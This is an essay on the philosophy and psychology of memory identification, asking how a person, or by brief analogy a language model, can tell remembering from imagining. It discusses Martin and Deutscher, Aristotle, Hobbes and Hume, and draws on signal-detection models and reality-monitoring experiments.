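# How a system can know that it is remembering: the problem of the faded trace in people and machines

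## Why a memory may be unable to show that it is one

Memory identification is when a person recognises that what has just come to mind is a memory, and not something imagined or guessed. People do this many times a day and seldom notice. Philosophers have long tried to explain how they do it, and psychologists have more recently studied it in experiments. It is hard to explain because a memory usually holds less than the experience it came from, and the experience is over by the time anyone remembers it. So it is unclear what in the memory could show that it came from an experience.

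The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the best-known example in their paper "Remembering" (1966). Someone asks a painter for an imaginary scene. He paints a farmyard, with a house of a certain shape and colour and several people in particular clothes, and believes that he has made it all up. His parents recognise it as a very accurate picture of a farm he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher concluded that the painter is remembering the farm, although he sincerely believes that he is not. Unlike him, his parents are in a position to know this. Hoerl (2014), in *Remembering events and remembering looks*, quotes the passage at length because so much of the later debate depends on it.

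The painter must have retained something of the farm over the years. A *trace* is whatever a past experience or input leaves in a system that can later affect what the system does. A *memory image* is the picture-like state a person has while recalling a scene. If Martin and Deutscher are right, the painter has carried a trace since childhood and has a memory image at the easel, and he lacks only the recognition that the image is a memory.

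The word "trace" fits some machines too. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text one word (or piece of a word) at a time. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, which hold what it has learned. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Its *context window* is the text it can read while producing the next word. As with the painter, we can ask whether such a system can tell what it received from what it made up.

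### The causal condition

Martin and Deutscher count the painter as remembering because they define memory by its causes. *Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) sets out the definition, which has three conditions. First, the person represents the past thing within certain limits of accuracy. Second, he observed it at the time or, if it was something private such as an itch, it was his own. Third, his past experience was "operative" in producing a state, or a series of states, that was in turn operative in producing his present representation. An operative cause need not be indispensable, since the same result might have come about in another way.

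The condition about causes needs the most elaboration, because the wrong kind of causal chain can satisfy a loose version of it. Suppose Kent has an accident and tells Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, and Gray later tells him the story. Kent can now describe the first accident accurately, and his experience of it started the causal chain that led to his description. Martin and Deutscher still say he does not remember it, since everything he can now report came to him through Gray. To exclude such cases, they require that the experience leave a trace whose structure corresponds to the thing experienced, and that this trace contribute to the recall even when a prompt triggers it.

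They do not require the trace to be inside the head. They imagine creatures who can remember only while connected to a metal box, made in a factory and given to them at birth. The creatures do not look things up in the box, but remember as people do, by means of it. A student who burns chemistry formulae into his palm with a hot needle and feels for them during the examination remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read in the book, even though the whole causal chain stays within his body.

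Other philosophers have criticized this definition. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, reports the objection that many experiences can shape a single trace, which makes it hard to say that the trace links a memory to one particular event. Hoerl objects to the painter example. On his account, the painter remembers what things such as farmyards and peasants' dresses look like, and he uses this knowledge consciously, as anyone painting from imagination must. But he also has to choose how to draw the house, and the childhood visit can influence that choice without his noticing. Hoerl is also suspicious of the stipulation that the painter saw the farm only once, since people can remember repeated events, such as several visits to the Louvre that they can no longer tell apart. If repeated encounters count and awareness is not required, then nearly every use of visual imagery counts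 as a memory of past events, because all of it draws on things the person has seen.

This is a real difficulty for the definition, but much less of one for the problem of how a system can know that it is remembering, because even on Hoerl's description, one particular visit shaped the picture and the painter found nothing in his own mind that revealed it.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

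What makes a state a memory? How can the person who has it tell that it is a memory? Is the memory accurate? Is the person justified in trusting it?

Whether a thought is true and whether you imagined it are separate questions. Someone might once have told you that Accra is the capital of Guinea, when the capital is Conakry. If you retained this, it seems to qualify as a memory according to *Memory identification and its failures* (Teroni, 2024). *Remembering Memory* (Bernecker, 2025) is stricter and holds that a memory must be true. On either view, the error is no reason to say that you imagined it.

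Suppose that a scene comes to mind and feels familiar, and that you are inclined to treat familiar scenes as memories. Bernecker argues that this inclination does not justify treating the scene as a memory. You would need independent evidence that real memories feel familiar more often than fantasies do, and you cannot get that evidence by reflecting on the scene.

It is damaging to confuse what makes a state a memory with how the rememberer can tell that it is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) separates two kinds of marker that distinguish remembering from imagining. A theorist can use a third-person marker, such as a causal link to the original experience, but the rememberer usually has no access to it. A first-person marker, such as the vividness of an image, is available to the rememberer but may mislead. Bernecker objected to a psychological theory of how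 people judge the source of their memories because its clues separate memory from imagination only imperfectly. The encyclopedia points out that this is a good objection to a theory of what memory is, but not to a theory of how people tell, since people do get it wrong.

### The argument

With the questions apart, one can state the problem as an argument:

1. A state is a memory because of its causal history.
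2. The rememberer has only the present state to go on.
3. A faded trace gives that state no feature that an invented state could not also have.
4. The original experience cannot come back for comparison.

Therefore the trace cannot certify its own origin.

This conclusion is uncomfortable because people plainly do tell memories from inventions much of the time. In 1954 the philosopher R. F. Holland, whom Hoerl discusses, described an argument that memories must therefore carry some inner sign of their connection with the past. According to this argument, without such a sign nobody would have learned to distinguish memory from imagination. Holland called the sign a "memory indicator" and argued that attempts to say what it is had fared badly.

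Several well-known answers deny premise 3 and name a feature that memories have and inventions lack. David Hume proposed force and vivacity, holding that memory images are fainter than perceptions but livelier than imaginings. Bernecker's list of other candidates includes William James's "warmth and intimacy", familiarity, a feeling of pastness and the way some memories come to mind involuntarily. Bertrand Russell accepted half of the premise. He wrote that memory images and imagination images "do not differ in their intrinsic qualities, so far as ..." (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*). In his view, they differ because a feeling of belief accompanies the memory image, and familiarity leads people to trust that image.

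Answers that appeal to comparison challenge premise 4. Thomas Hobbes held that a person notices parts missing from the image, which seems to require some grasp of the fuller original. In a more modest version, the experience is gone, and the mind instead compares a present item with the stored trace.

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, rejected premise 2. He argued that someone who remembers breakfast knows the past breakfast directly, and does not infer it from a present image. Hoerl also rejects it, but for a different reason. In *Remembering Events* (2014), he briefly argues that remembering is something a person does, and that people generally know what they are doing without having to look for a sign of it.

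Premise 1 also has opponents. Some define remembering as still knowing what one once learned. On this definition, the painter does not remember the farm, because knowledge requires belief and he does not believe that the farm existed. Others, according to the 2017 encyclopedia entry, deny that remembering requires retaining any content from the original experience. Both views change which states count as memory rather than imagination, but neither explains how anyone can tell from the inside which of the two a state is.

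The remaining view is that people infer where a memory came from by weighing several clues, such as how much detail it has. Someone who holds this view can accept all four premises and deny only that people need proof that they are remembering, because a good estimate is enough.

### Aristotle's version

Aristotle raised this puzzle long before Hume, in *On Memory and Reminiscence* (about 350 BC; trans. J. I. Beare, 1930). He compared perception to pressing a seal into a surface. In some people no impression forms, because the surface is like running water or is too worn or too hard. He then asked whether a person who remembers is remembering the impression or the thing that made it. The first answer implies that nobody remembers anything absent, while the second leaves unexplained how a person can remember an absent thing when he perceives only the impression.

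Aristotle compared a memory image to a painted figure, which is both a picture and a likeness. One can look at a portrait of a man called Coriscus simply as a painted figure or as a portrait of Coriscus, and the two experiences differ although the panel is the same. Similarly, a memory image is just a thought when taken by itself, but when taken as a likeness of something else, it serves as a reminder of it.

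This allowed Aristotle to explain mistakes. Sometimes an image left by an earlier perception comes to mind and the person doubts whether it is a memory. When he begins to see it as a likeness, he suddenly recollects having seen or heard the thing. The opposite happened to Antipheron of Oreus and others whom Aristotle describes as deranged. They spoke of their imaginings as things that had happened to them, because they mistook those imaginings for likenesses.

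The comparison with a portrait explains well how a present image can be *about* an absent thing, but it does not fully explain how people can tell that they are remembering. Antipheron looked at his images exactly as a real rememberer does. His images had no original, and seeing an image as a likeness does not reveal whether it has one.

As Sisko explains in *Space, time and phantasms in Aristotle, De Memoria 2, 452B7-25*, Aristotle later added a requirement about time. A person who remembers must use the image as a copy and also be aware, even if only indefinitely, of when the original experience occurred. Aristotle then concluded that nobody can remember without supposing that he remembers. His account therefore allows for Antipheron, who wrongly thought he was remembering, but not for Martin and Deutscher's painter, who is supposed to remember without thinking that he does. The doubter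 who has not yet seen his image as a likeness is not a counterexample, since on Aristotle's terms he is not yet remembering.

### Why this is not scepticism about the past

Russell observed that we can suppose, without contradiction, that the world began five minutes ago, with people who seem to remember years that never happened. He did not offer this as a serious possibility. According to Bernecker, the hypothesis is coherent because memories carry no marker that shows they are genuine.

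The painter needs a way to tell which of his present states come from experience and which from invention. This problem is distinct from scepticism about the past, because he would still face it even with proof that the world is old, that the farm existed, and that most of what people take for memories really are memories.

Conversely, solving the painter's problem would not answer the sceptic. Suppose every real memory came with a distinctive feeling that no invention had. The painter could then tell whether he was remembering. But the people in Russell's world, which began five minutes ago, have minds exactly like ours, so they would have the same feeling about a past that never happened.

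Reid saw that the two problems share a root. He argued that if a person who remembers is only ever aware of a present idea, no argument can lead from that idea to the past, just as none can lead from ideas of sense to physical objects. This shared root is a reason to examine premise 2 closely, but it does not make the problems identical.

Premise 3 could mean two things. The first is that a state with no past behind it could have any feature that a memory has. Russell's five-minute world shows this, and it follows that no present feature guarantees a state's origin. The second is that no feature is in fact more common among memories than among inventions. Neither the five-minute world nor the painter, who is one imaginary man, supports this claim, and settling it takes evidence about real memories and real imaginings. The argument therefore proves, at most, that a memory cannot guarantee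 its origin, and leaves open whether a memory can provide good evidence of it.

### Three tests for an answer

Teroni, who himself favours the feeling of familiarity, proposes three constraints that any account of memory identification should meet.

The *immediacy* constraint is that identifying a memory should rest fairly directly on the present state itself. Teroni contrasts this with inferring where the state came from, as when the word "Conakry" pops into your head hours after someone asked you for the capital of Guinea, and you reason that you must have learned it at school. People do sometimes identify memories this way. The painter fails to make such an inference, perhaps because he has forgotten so much of that time in his life that memory does not occur to him as an explanation. But people usually know at once that they are remembering, without having to infer it.

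This constraint is the most contestable of the three. Teroni openly assumes that identification rests on some cue available to the person, which a defender of groundless knowledge would deny. The constraint also counts against inference from clues before anyone has looked at the evidence, though an inference that ran quickly and unnoticed might feel just as immediate as a direct sign.

According to the *comprehensiveness* constraint, an account is better the more kinds of memory it covers, other things being equal. Teroni has in mind both episodic memory, which preserves a past experience, such as the sight of a scene or the taste of a wine, and propositional memory, which preserves a fact, such as that Napoleon died in his bed. The two often occur together, as when a person pictures a party and also remembers which town it was in, and people don't seem to switch methods of identifying memories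 partway through. An account that works only for mental images would therefore leave out a good deal. Teroni still leaves open that people may identify different memories in different ways.

Under the *co-omission* constraint, an account should allow for two kinds of error and ideally explain them. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to recognise a real memory as a memory. The painter makes this error, as does someone who dismisses a memory image as imagination because it is so blurred. In an *error of commission*, a person mistakes something imagined or suggested for a memory. In Teroni's example, someone who has completely forgotten an event hears a witness describe it, pictures it from the description and then believes that he remembers it.

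Some views clearly fail this constraint. Jean-Paul Sartre claimed that whenever people imagine something, they are aware of imagining it. As Arcangeli and Dokic (2024) point out in *Two levels of confusion between imagination and memory*, this rules out mistaking an imagining for a memory. Aristotle's claim that nobody remembers unawares rules out errors of omission, at least in name. A theory that proposed an inner sign present in every memory and no imagining would fail less obviously. It would have to attribute every mistake to inattention, even though such a sign would seem to be the ideal answer to the argument. Teroni accepts that inattention causes some errors of omission, but in the case of the blurred image the fault lies in how little the person's memory retrieved.

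## Faintness as the sign of a memory

The simplest proposed marker of a memory is its strength. Seeing a face is more forceful than remembering it, and the memory weakens over the years. If remembering a face were also more forceful than inventing one, a person could tell perceptions, memories and imaginings apart by their strength alone.

Hobbes contributed to this view in *Leviathan* (1651), where the chapter *Of Imagination* describes imagination as "decaying sense". He explained the decay mechanically. An object causes a motion inside the body that continues after the object has gone, as waves keep rolling after the wind drops. Newer impressions then obscure this motion, as sunlight hides stars that are still shining. Hobbes treated "imagination" and "memory" as two names for what remains. People say "imagination" when they mean the image itself, and "memory" when they mean that it is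 old and fading.

This definition explains how remembering differs from seeing, but not how it differs from inventing. Hobbes distinguished "simple" images, such as a horse one has seen, from "compound" ones, such as a centaur put together from a man and a horse. But both are made of faded perceptions, so a person cannot tell them apart by their faintness.

### Hume's two marks

David Hume put memory and imagination at different points on the scale of liveliness. In his terms, an *impression* is a perception or feeling as it first occurs, and an *idea* is a later copy of it. In *Of the ideas of the memory and imagination*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he held that some copies keep much of the original's liveliness and others lose it all. The lively copies are memories, which fall somewhere between impressions and pure ideas. The others are imaginings, which are faint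 and hard to hold steady in the mind.

Hume's second mark of memory is that it has to keep the order and form of the original experience, while imagination can rearrange its materials freely, as poets do when they invent winged horses and fiery dragons. A historian may describe a later event first because it makes a better story, but if he is careful, he notes the change and so puts the event back in its place. When someone remembers events in the wrong order, Hume blames a defect in their memory.

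Later in the same work, in *Of the impressions of the senses and memory*, Hume asked which of these marks a person could use to tell memory from imagination. Both take their simplest materials from past impressions, so the materials cannot tell them apart. Their order does differ, but nobody can check it, because that would mean calling back the past impression and comparing it with the present idea. That leaves only strength. *'Lively' Memory and 'Past' Memory* argues that Hume gives up order as a mark altogether here because he saw that it does not fit his general theory of ideas.

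Hume is right that order does not help the rememberer, and his reason is premise 4 of the argument in the previous section. But his argument by elimination depends on a complete list of candidates, and he lists only three. He does not consider, for example, whether it matters that an image came to mind unbidden.

### Hume's own hard cases

Hume saw that the strength of an idea sometimes misleads people about whether it is a memory. Liars who repeat their lies often enough come to believe them and remember them as real. This is an error of commission, in which repetition gives an invented idea the force that experience normally gives. A memory can also fade until the person cannot tell whether it is a memory or pure fancy. If he decides that it is fancy, he makes an error of omission.

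Faintness explains fairly well how people tell that they are remembering. The account allows for both kinds of error, as Teroni says a theory must, and it explains both as cases where a state is too strong or too faint for its origin.

Liveliness works much worse as an account of what a memory is. If any lively idea is a memory, then a liar who has repeated a story until it feels lively remembers something that never happened. Faint memories are also a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that when Hume says that someone has mistaken a faint memory for imagination, he already assumes that something other than liveliness makes it a memory.

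Hume describes two men who lived through the same event. One remembers it well and tries to remind the other by going over the time, the place, the company and what everyone said. The listener pictures all this but takes it for fiction. Then his friend happens to mention a detail that brings the whole event back. According to Hume, the listener now has the same ideas as before, and only the feeling that comes with them has changed.

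This is good evidence that recognising a memory involves more than its content, because the content stays the same when the recognition arrives. It is weaker evidence that the additional factor is strength. The listener may have pictured the scene clearly while he still thought it was fiction, and what he gained could have been familiarity or simple belief. The new feeling also doesn't guarantee that a memory is real, since the man in Teroni's example, who mistakes a witness's story for his own memory, might have the same feeling.

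Martin and Deutscher's painter raises a similar doubt. He paints a detailed and very accurate picture of a farm he has seen, but believes he invented it. Hume would presumably say that the painter makes this mistake because his memory has lost its force. But the image behind such a picture cannot have been especially dim or sketchy, so if "force" means clarity, he ought to have recognised the farm.

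Hume could answer that force is different from clarity. *Hume's Account of Memory* (McDonough, 2002) quotes a passage from the appendix to the *Treatise* in which Hume tries out "superior force, or vivacity, or solidity, or firmness, or steadiness" and then admits that the proper name for the feeling is belief. This answer deals with the painter, who has a clear image but doesn't believe that the scene was real. It also removes most of the explanation, because we wanted to know what leads people to believe that a scene comes from their past, and the answer would be that they have a feeling of believing it.

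### More charitable readings

McDonough thinks Hume's critics have been too harsh. Preserved order is a sensible first answer to what makes an idea a memory, and liveliness is a sensible answer to how people can tell that it is one, but Hume did not keep the two questions separate. Some of Hume's remarks, including those about liars and worn-out memories, fit the view that liveliness is a fallible way to recognize a memory. Elsewhere he writes as though liveliness were the entire difference between memory and imagination.

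McDonough's explanation is that Hume lacked the idea that a memory must be caused by the experience it represents, which Martin and Deutscher made explicit only in 1966. Without that requirement, even preserved order is not enough to identify a memory. McDonough imagines a musician in Siberia who hums a tune that just popped into her head and happens to match the Beatles' "Yesterday" note for note. She is not remembering the song, because it played no part in producing her tune.

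The missing idea also made it hard for Hume to distinguish two ways of sorting mental states. Suppose your chili came fifth in last year's cook-off. You might remember this correctly, misremember the chili as coming first, or daydream about winning. Sometimes we want to separate both memories, correct and incorrect, from the daydream, and a feeling seems suited to that. At other times we want to separate the correct memory from the other two, which requires comparing it with what happened. McDonough suggests that Hume moved between these aims without noticing, and used a different mark of memory for each.

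In *Hume on Memory and Causation* (1985), Daniel Flage agrees that people use liveliness to recognize memories, but he thinks Hume's remarks about order reveal the structure of a memory idea. On his reading, to remember is to think of something under the description "the past impression that caused this present image and closely resembles it," so a memory differs from an imagining in what the person is thinking. McDonough replies that Hume never says that memories have this structure, and that Hume would surely have mentioned a causal requirement if he held one, since his contemporaries did not take it for granted.

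Even if Flage is right about Hume, his reading does not help anyone identify a memory. Antipheron, in Aristotle's example, could have thought of his fantasies as effects and copies of past experience, and he would have been wrong. The painter's image of the farm is an effect and copy of past experience, but he does not think of it as one.

A third defence concerns Hume's habits as a writer. Bozzo (2021), in *Faint Impressions, Forceful Ideas*, points out that Hume often states a universal rule, admits some exceptions and keeps the rule because the exceptions are rare. For example, he says that impressions are stronger than ideas, but admits that ideas can come close to impressions in sleep, fever or madness, and that some impressions are very faint. This is reasonable for a rule of thumb but less convincing for memory, because Hume himself says that we are "frequently in doubt" about memories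 that have grown weak. Every memory is liable to fade, so we should expect these exceptions among old memories in general.

### Memory and imagination on one scale

Early researchers on perception assumed that each person has a fixed inner threshold, below which nothing registers. According to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, later researchers have abandoned that assumption in favour of *signal detection theory*, a mathematical account of how an observer decides whether a signal is present when the evidence is noisy. In this theory, the strength of the evidence varies from one occasion to the next, even when the situation is the same. The observer answers "yes" whenever the strength exceeds a *criterion*, which the observer can set high or low.

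To apply this to Hume, we can assign a strength to every image that comes to mind. We can also suppose that the strengths of imagined scenes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that those of fresh memories follow one with a mean of 1.5 and the same standard deviation. These numbers are invented, but any others with the same ordering would give similar results. A sensible criterion is 0.75, halfway between the means. It is 0.75 standard deviations below the average fresh memory and the same distance above the average imagined scene, so 77% of fresh memories lie above it, as do 23% of imagined scenes, which are therefore mistaken for memories.

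Now let the memories fade until their mean is 0.5. The person can leave the criterion alone or lower it to allow for the fading:

| Memories | Criterion | Memories accepted | Imaginings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh (mean 1.5) | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| Faded (mean 0.5) | 0.75 | 40% | 23% |
| Faded (mean 0.5) | 0.25 | 60% | 40% |
| Faded (mean 0.5) | −0.25 | 77% | 60% |

With the old criterion, the person now rejects most of his real memories and accepts just as many imaginings as before. If he knows that childhood memories are usually dim, he might reasonably lower the criterion, but to accept 77% of the memories again he must also accept 60% of the imaginings. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. It cannot restore the distance between the two groups, which has shrunk from 1.5 spreads to 0.5.

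Fading does, however, make memories easier to tell apart from perceptions. If perceptions have a mean of 4 and the person counts anything above 2.75 as a perception, about 11% of fresh memories would be mistaken for perceptions, but only about 1% of faded ones. Faintness is therefore a good sign that one is not seeing something, but a poor sign that one is remembering it, because the fainter a memory gets, the more it resembles something imagined.

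None of this refutes Hume, who never claimed that people are infallible. Strength still carries some information about faded memories, since 40% is more than 23%. But if people relied on strength alone, they should do little better than guess about old, dim memories, and they should often mistake vivid fantasies for memories. Ordinary experience suggests otherwise. People can have a very dim image of a childhood kitchen and be certain that it is a memory, and they can picture a dragon in great detail without believing that they remember it. *Imagery* (2026), a review of research on mental images, uses such vivid but impossible objects to argue that vividness cannot be the only criterion for separating the real from the imagined.

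As McDonough notes, Hume was mostly concerned with remembering sensory experiences, but people also remember facts. Someone who remembers that Napoleon died in his bed may have no picture in mind, and so nothing that could be vivid or faint, unless "force" again just means belief.

### A threshold for reality

The upper part of Hume's scale, where perception meets imagery, has more experimental support. In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. None of them noticed the pictures. Her result seemed to show that people discount what they see when it matches what they are trying to imagine.

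Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, ran a modern version online. In each of ten trials, participants imagined a pattern of tilted stripes while looking at flickering visual noise, and rated the vividness of the image from 1 to 5. On the tenth, without warning, a real pattern slowly appeared in the noise until it was just about visible. For some participants it had the same tilt as the pattern they were imagining, and for others it was at right angles. The researchers then asked whether there had really been a pattern on the screen. Each person had only one trial of this kind, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for them.

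The experiment could separate three hypotheses. If the brain keeps imagery and perception apart, matching the tilts should make no difference. If people discount what they are trying to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, a matching image should make them less likely to call the pattern real. If the brain adds the two signals together, a matching image should make people more likely to call it real.

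The results supported addition. Of the 272 people in the final sample, 41% of those with a matching image judged the pattern real, compared with 25% of the others. Within the matching group, those who judged it real had also rated their own imagery as more vivid, at 3.12 on average compared with 2.16. Because they might have rated the pattern on the screen instead of their imagery, Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with 339 people in which no pattern ever appeared. Those who wrongly reported one again gave higher vividness ratings, 2.8 compared with 2.29.

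Their model of these results resembles the calculation above. Total strength is *V* + *αX*, where *V* is the signal from imagery, *X* is the signal from the screen and *α* is a weight. If the total exceeds a "reality threshold", the person judges the pattern real. On this account, people seldom confuse imagination with reality because imagery is usually too weak to cross the threshold, and a strong enough image would be indistinguishable from perception. In *The Fine Line Between Reality and Imaginary*, Dijkstra (2021) had already written that an earlier experiment of theirs confirmed that Hume was right about how hard it is to tell the two apart.

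The threshold is probably not fixed. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky's participants, who rarely saw projected images in daily life, had little reason to suspect one and so needed more evidence to call an image real. When Dijkstra and Fleming's own participants were asked the question again after some practice on real patterns, 55% of those in the first experiment changed their answer about the tenth trial, mostly from "imagined" to "real". The threshold may also differ between people. Among participants whose imagined pattern matched the real one, those who wrongly called the real pattern imaginary had reported *more* vivid imagery on earlier trials than those who called it real (2.48 against 2.11). If everyone had the same threshold, vivid imagers should have called the pattern real more often, so perhaps they have learned to require stronger evidence.

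These results call for caution because the final sample excluded 128 of the 400 people recruited, including 73 who could barely tell the two tilts apart and 36 who reported the wrong tilt. Vividness ratings are also hard to interpret. According to *Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range of internally generated visual experiences* (2026), some people have mental images without literally seeing anything in front of them, and may give a low rating because they are unsure what "seeing" an image means.

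Dijkstra and colleagues looked for the combined signal in the brain in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). They found that judgements of reality depended on the combined strength of activity from imagery and perception in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region. Changes in activity there predicted when people would confuse imagery and perception. Nakamura and Lau add in a commentary, *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (2025), that higher brain regions monitor these signals.

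Researchers still disagree about whether the brain judges what is real by vividness alone. Lau has proposed that it has a separate signal for reality, while Fleming and Dijkstra regard vividness as the main cue. Supporters of both views are now testing them together. In *How does your brain know what's real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, including Dijkstra (2026), analysed two existing sets of brain scans and found candidate regions that may distinguish perceiving from imagining whatever the content, which they present as a basis for the main tests. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) now argue that sensory richness gives only graded evidence of reality, and that the brain must weigh it with other cues, such as whether the person is controlling the image.

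### From perception to memory

All these experiments compare perception with imagery. Nobody in them had to decide whether an image was a memory or an invention. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* keeps the two tasks apart by name: "reality testing" is telling real from imagined while perceiving, and "reality monitoring" is telling them apart in memory. (Dijkstra and Fleming use the second term for perception as well.)

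Some of this work counts remembering as imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming also reanalysed brain scans of 35 people and found that the same regions track the vividness of imagery and the visibility of real pictures. In the imagery task, participants saw two pictures and a few moments later had to imagine one of them, so they were recalling something they had just seen. The comparison therefore places recall with invention on the weak side of the scale, as Hobbes did.

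People could still apply a threshold of strength to their mental images and treat those above it as memories. But Dijkstra and Fleming's explanation of why a threshold usually works for perception would not apply, because it depends on perceptions normally being much stronger than images. An old memory has no such advantage over a newly invented image.

Brain research comparing remembering with imagining has found that each activates some regions more strongly than the other does. *Defining imagination* (2026) reports that the parahippocampal cortex and the retrosplenial complex, which handle the context of events, respond more to remembered events than to imagined future ones. The front of the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex show the reverse, perhaps because assembling an event that never happened takes extra work. A researcher with a scanner could use this contrast as a third-person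 marker of remembering.

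## Comparing a memory with what it is missing

In 1640, eleven years before *Leviathan*, Hobbes suggested in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* that people recognise a memory by what it lacks. He described someone who pictures a city he once visited, finds that streets and houses he expects are missing, and concludes that the image is old. Faintness still matters on this view, but it means a loss of detail rather than of force. The person remembering also seems to need a way to compare the present image with the fuller one it came from, which Hume later ruled out.

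### The sixth sense and the foreign city

Hobbes observed that people notice their own conceptions (his word for images or ideas of things) as well as the things around them. When a conception of the same thing returns, we notice that we have had it before. The five senses cannot do this, because they detect only what is present, and noticing that a conception has returned involves thinking of something past. He therefore counted this ability as a sixth, inward sense and called it remembrance.

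Hobbes then explained how the sixth sense works. A clear conception represents the parts of a thing separately, while an obscure one represents only the whole. Perception gives us clear conceptions, which decay over time. When a decayed conception returns, "we find missing somewhat that we expected", and so we judge that it is past.

Hobbes used the example of a visitor to a foreign city. While the visitor is there, he sees whole streets, particular houses, and even parts of houses. After he leaves, he forgets a house or a turning here and there but still remembers the city. Later he loses more of the particulars and remembers it less well. Eventually he can recall only "a mass of building", and by then he has almost forgotten the place. Hobbes compared this to seeing the city from far away, because distance and time both remove the small parts first.

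Hobbes finished by asking why remembrance should not be "nothing else but the missing of parts" that people expect once they have a conception of the whole. This suggestion goes much further than his earlier claim that people notice a conception is past because parts of it are missing. If remembering consists of missing parts, people remember more as they forget more. The visitor who retains only a mass of building is missing the most, yet Hobbes says this visitor has nearly forgotten the city. The earlier claim is more plausible, and it is the one that bears on the painter.

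### The dreamer

Hobbes thought that dreams are as clear as perception, because nothing reaches a sleeper's senses to obscure them. A dreamer therefore finds no parts missing and takes everything as present. To think that he was dreaming, he would have to think of his conceptions as past, and therefore as less clear than perception, when they are just as clear. Hobbes concluded that nobody can know that he is dreaming, though he may dream that he doubts whether he is. On his account, this clarity also explains why people in dreams do not wonder how they got to a strange place. Only something very odd, such as falling from a height without being hurt, makes them suspicious, and then they usually wake up.

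Some people do realise in the middle of a dream that they are dreaming, so the conclusion is false. The mistake seems to be assuming that obscurity is the only clue. Even in a clear dream, a dreamer who finds himself flying can work out that he is dreaming, because people cannot fly.

Hobbes's remarks about what happens after waking matter more for memory. Suppose a man dreams of ordinary things in their ordinary order, and also dreams that he lay down to sleep in the place where he later wakes. Hobbes admitted that he knew of no sign by which this man could tell whether he had been dreaming, and he was not surprised that people sometimes report their dreams as fact. After the man wakes, his memory of the dream decays and loses parts, as his memory of a real journey would. From the missing parts he could conclude at most that he has had this conception before, not whether he got it from a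 city or from a dream.

In *De Corpore* (1655), Hobbes gave memory a larger role. He argued that we notice our own sensing by memory, because anyone who perceives that he has perceived is remembering. He thought ordinary perception depends on memory too, because we judge objects by comparing one image with another, and we could not do this unless the motion that made the earlier image stayed in the sense organs for a while. In his view, a man who had only sight and looked forever at one unchanging thing would not really see it.

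This account is reasonable for comparisons over short intervals, when the earlier image is still there. It does not explain the case of the foreign city, because the visitor's clear image has decayed into the obscure one and he no longer has two images to compare.

In the same book Hobbes repeated his distinction from *Leviathan* between considering an image in itself and considering it as old. McIntyre (2015), in *The Money of Fools*, takes this to mean that the same image can be a memory or an imagining, depending on its role in a person's thinking. For example, you might picture a friend's face while wondering how she is now, or while recalling how things were when you last met. Like Aristotle's comparison with a portrait, Hobbes's distinction does not help anyone avoid Antipheron's mistake, since Antipheron could easily have considered his fantasies as old.

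### Testing the argument

Hobbes's account of how the visitor recognises his memory has four steps:

1. An image of the city comes to mind.
2. The image lacks certain parts.
3. The visitor expects those parts, and so notices that they are missing.
4. He therefore judges that the image is of something past.

If the expectation in step 3 comes from stored detail, that detail is not lost. If the visitor expects a green door on the corner house because he remembers that the house had one, he need only add the door to his picture.

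Falkenstein, in *Hobbes, Human nature I-III*, rejects the account because Hobbes assumes the ability he set out to explain. To judge that an image has lost something, a person must remember what it used to be like, and must remember this in some way other than by noticing missing parts.

The expectation could instead come from general knowledge. This avoids the circle, but it no longer separates memory from imagination. The visitor knows that cities have streets and houses have windows, so he can expect them without remembering any in particular. But someone who imagines a city on the moon may picture only a grey mass with a few towers. He also knows that buildings have windows and finds none in his image, so step 4 would lead him to conclude, wrongly, that he has been there.

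Step 4 also has problems. A traveller on a distant hill sees a mass of buildings and knows that it contains houses he cannot make out. Hobbes insists that this view is like a memory, but the traveller does not conclude that he is seeing something past. Presumably he knows that he is seeing, not remembering, because his eyes are open and the view changes as he walks. If so, he doesn't need to notice missing parts to tell the two apart.

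Very good memories cause the opposite problem. Someone who learned a short telephone number this morning may recall every digit. Since nothing is missing, he has no sign that he is remembering, and by Hobbes's reasoning about dreams he should take the number for something present. Facts are also difficult for the account, because the fact that Napoleon died in his bed does not lose details one by one as a remembered scene can. The account covers only blurred memories of complicated scenes, which is rather little by the standard of Teroni's comprehensiveness constraint.

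McIntyre defends Hobbes by narrowing the claim. He agrees that people can recognise decay only by comparing the conception with how it was when they first formed it. But he takes Hobbes to be describing a person who already knows he has seen the thing. The account is then not circular, because Hobbes is no longer explaining how that person knows. However, it also does not help the painter, who does not know he has seen the farm and has no reason to think anything is missing from his picture.

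McIntyre also compares a decayed memory to a blurred photograph, which is still a photograph of a certain thing because light from that thing produced it. Fifteen seconds of blurred film from a forest prove that *something* walked past the camera, though a viewer may be wrong to think it was Sasquatch. The comparison explains well how a poor memory can still be of a particular event, and it suggests how people might detect a loss without having the original. People can see that a photograph is blurred without visiting the place, because they know what sharp photographs look like. But they can't tell from the blur whether the camera was pointed at a street or at a model of one.

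### An outline with gaps in it

The visitor's expectation could contain an outline of the particular city, although the argument so far has assumed that it must contain either the missing detail or something true of cities in general. He might remember that a street ran from the bridge to the market, bent left halfway along, and had a row of shops on one side, without remembering what any of the shops sold. This outline is specific to one city, so he did not get it from general knowledge, and it does not contain the missing detail. He still knows from it that something was there and that he has forgotten what it was.

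This is the best reply Hobbes could give, and it fits his text. By his definition, an obscure conception still represents the whole object, and people expect the parts "after they have a conception of the whole".

The reply also distinguishes missing parts from undecided ones. If you invent a street, the third shop sells nothing in particular until you choose, and a bakery will do as well as a tailor's. But when the visitor tries to recall the third shop, some answers may seem wrong to him.

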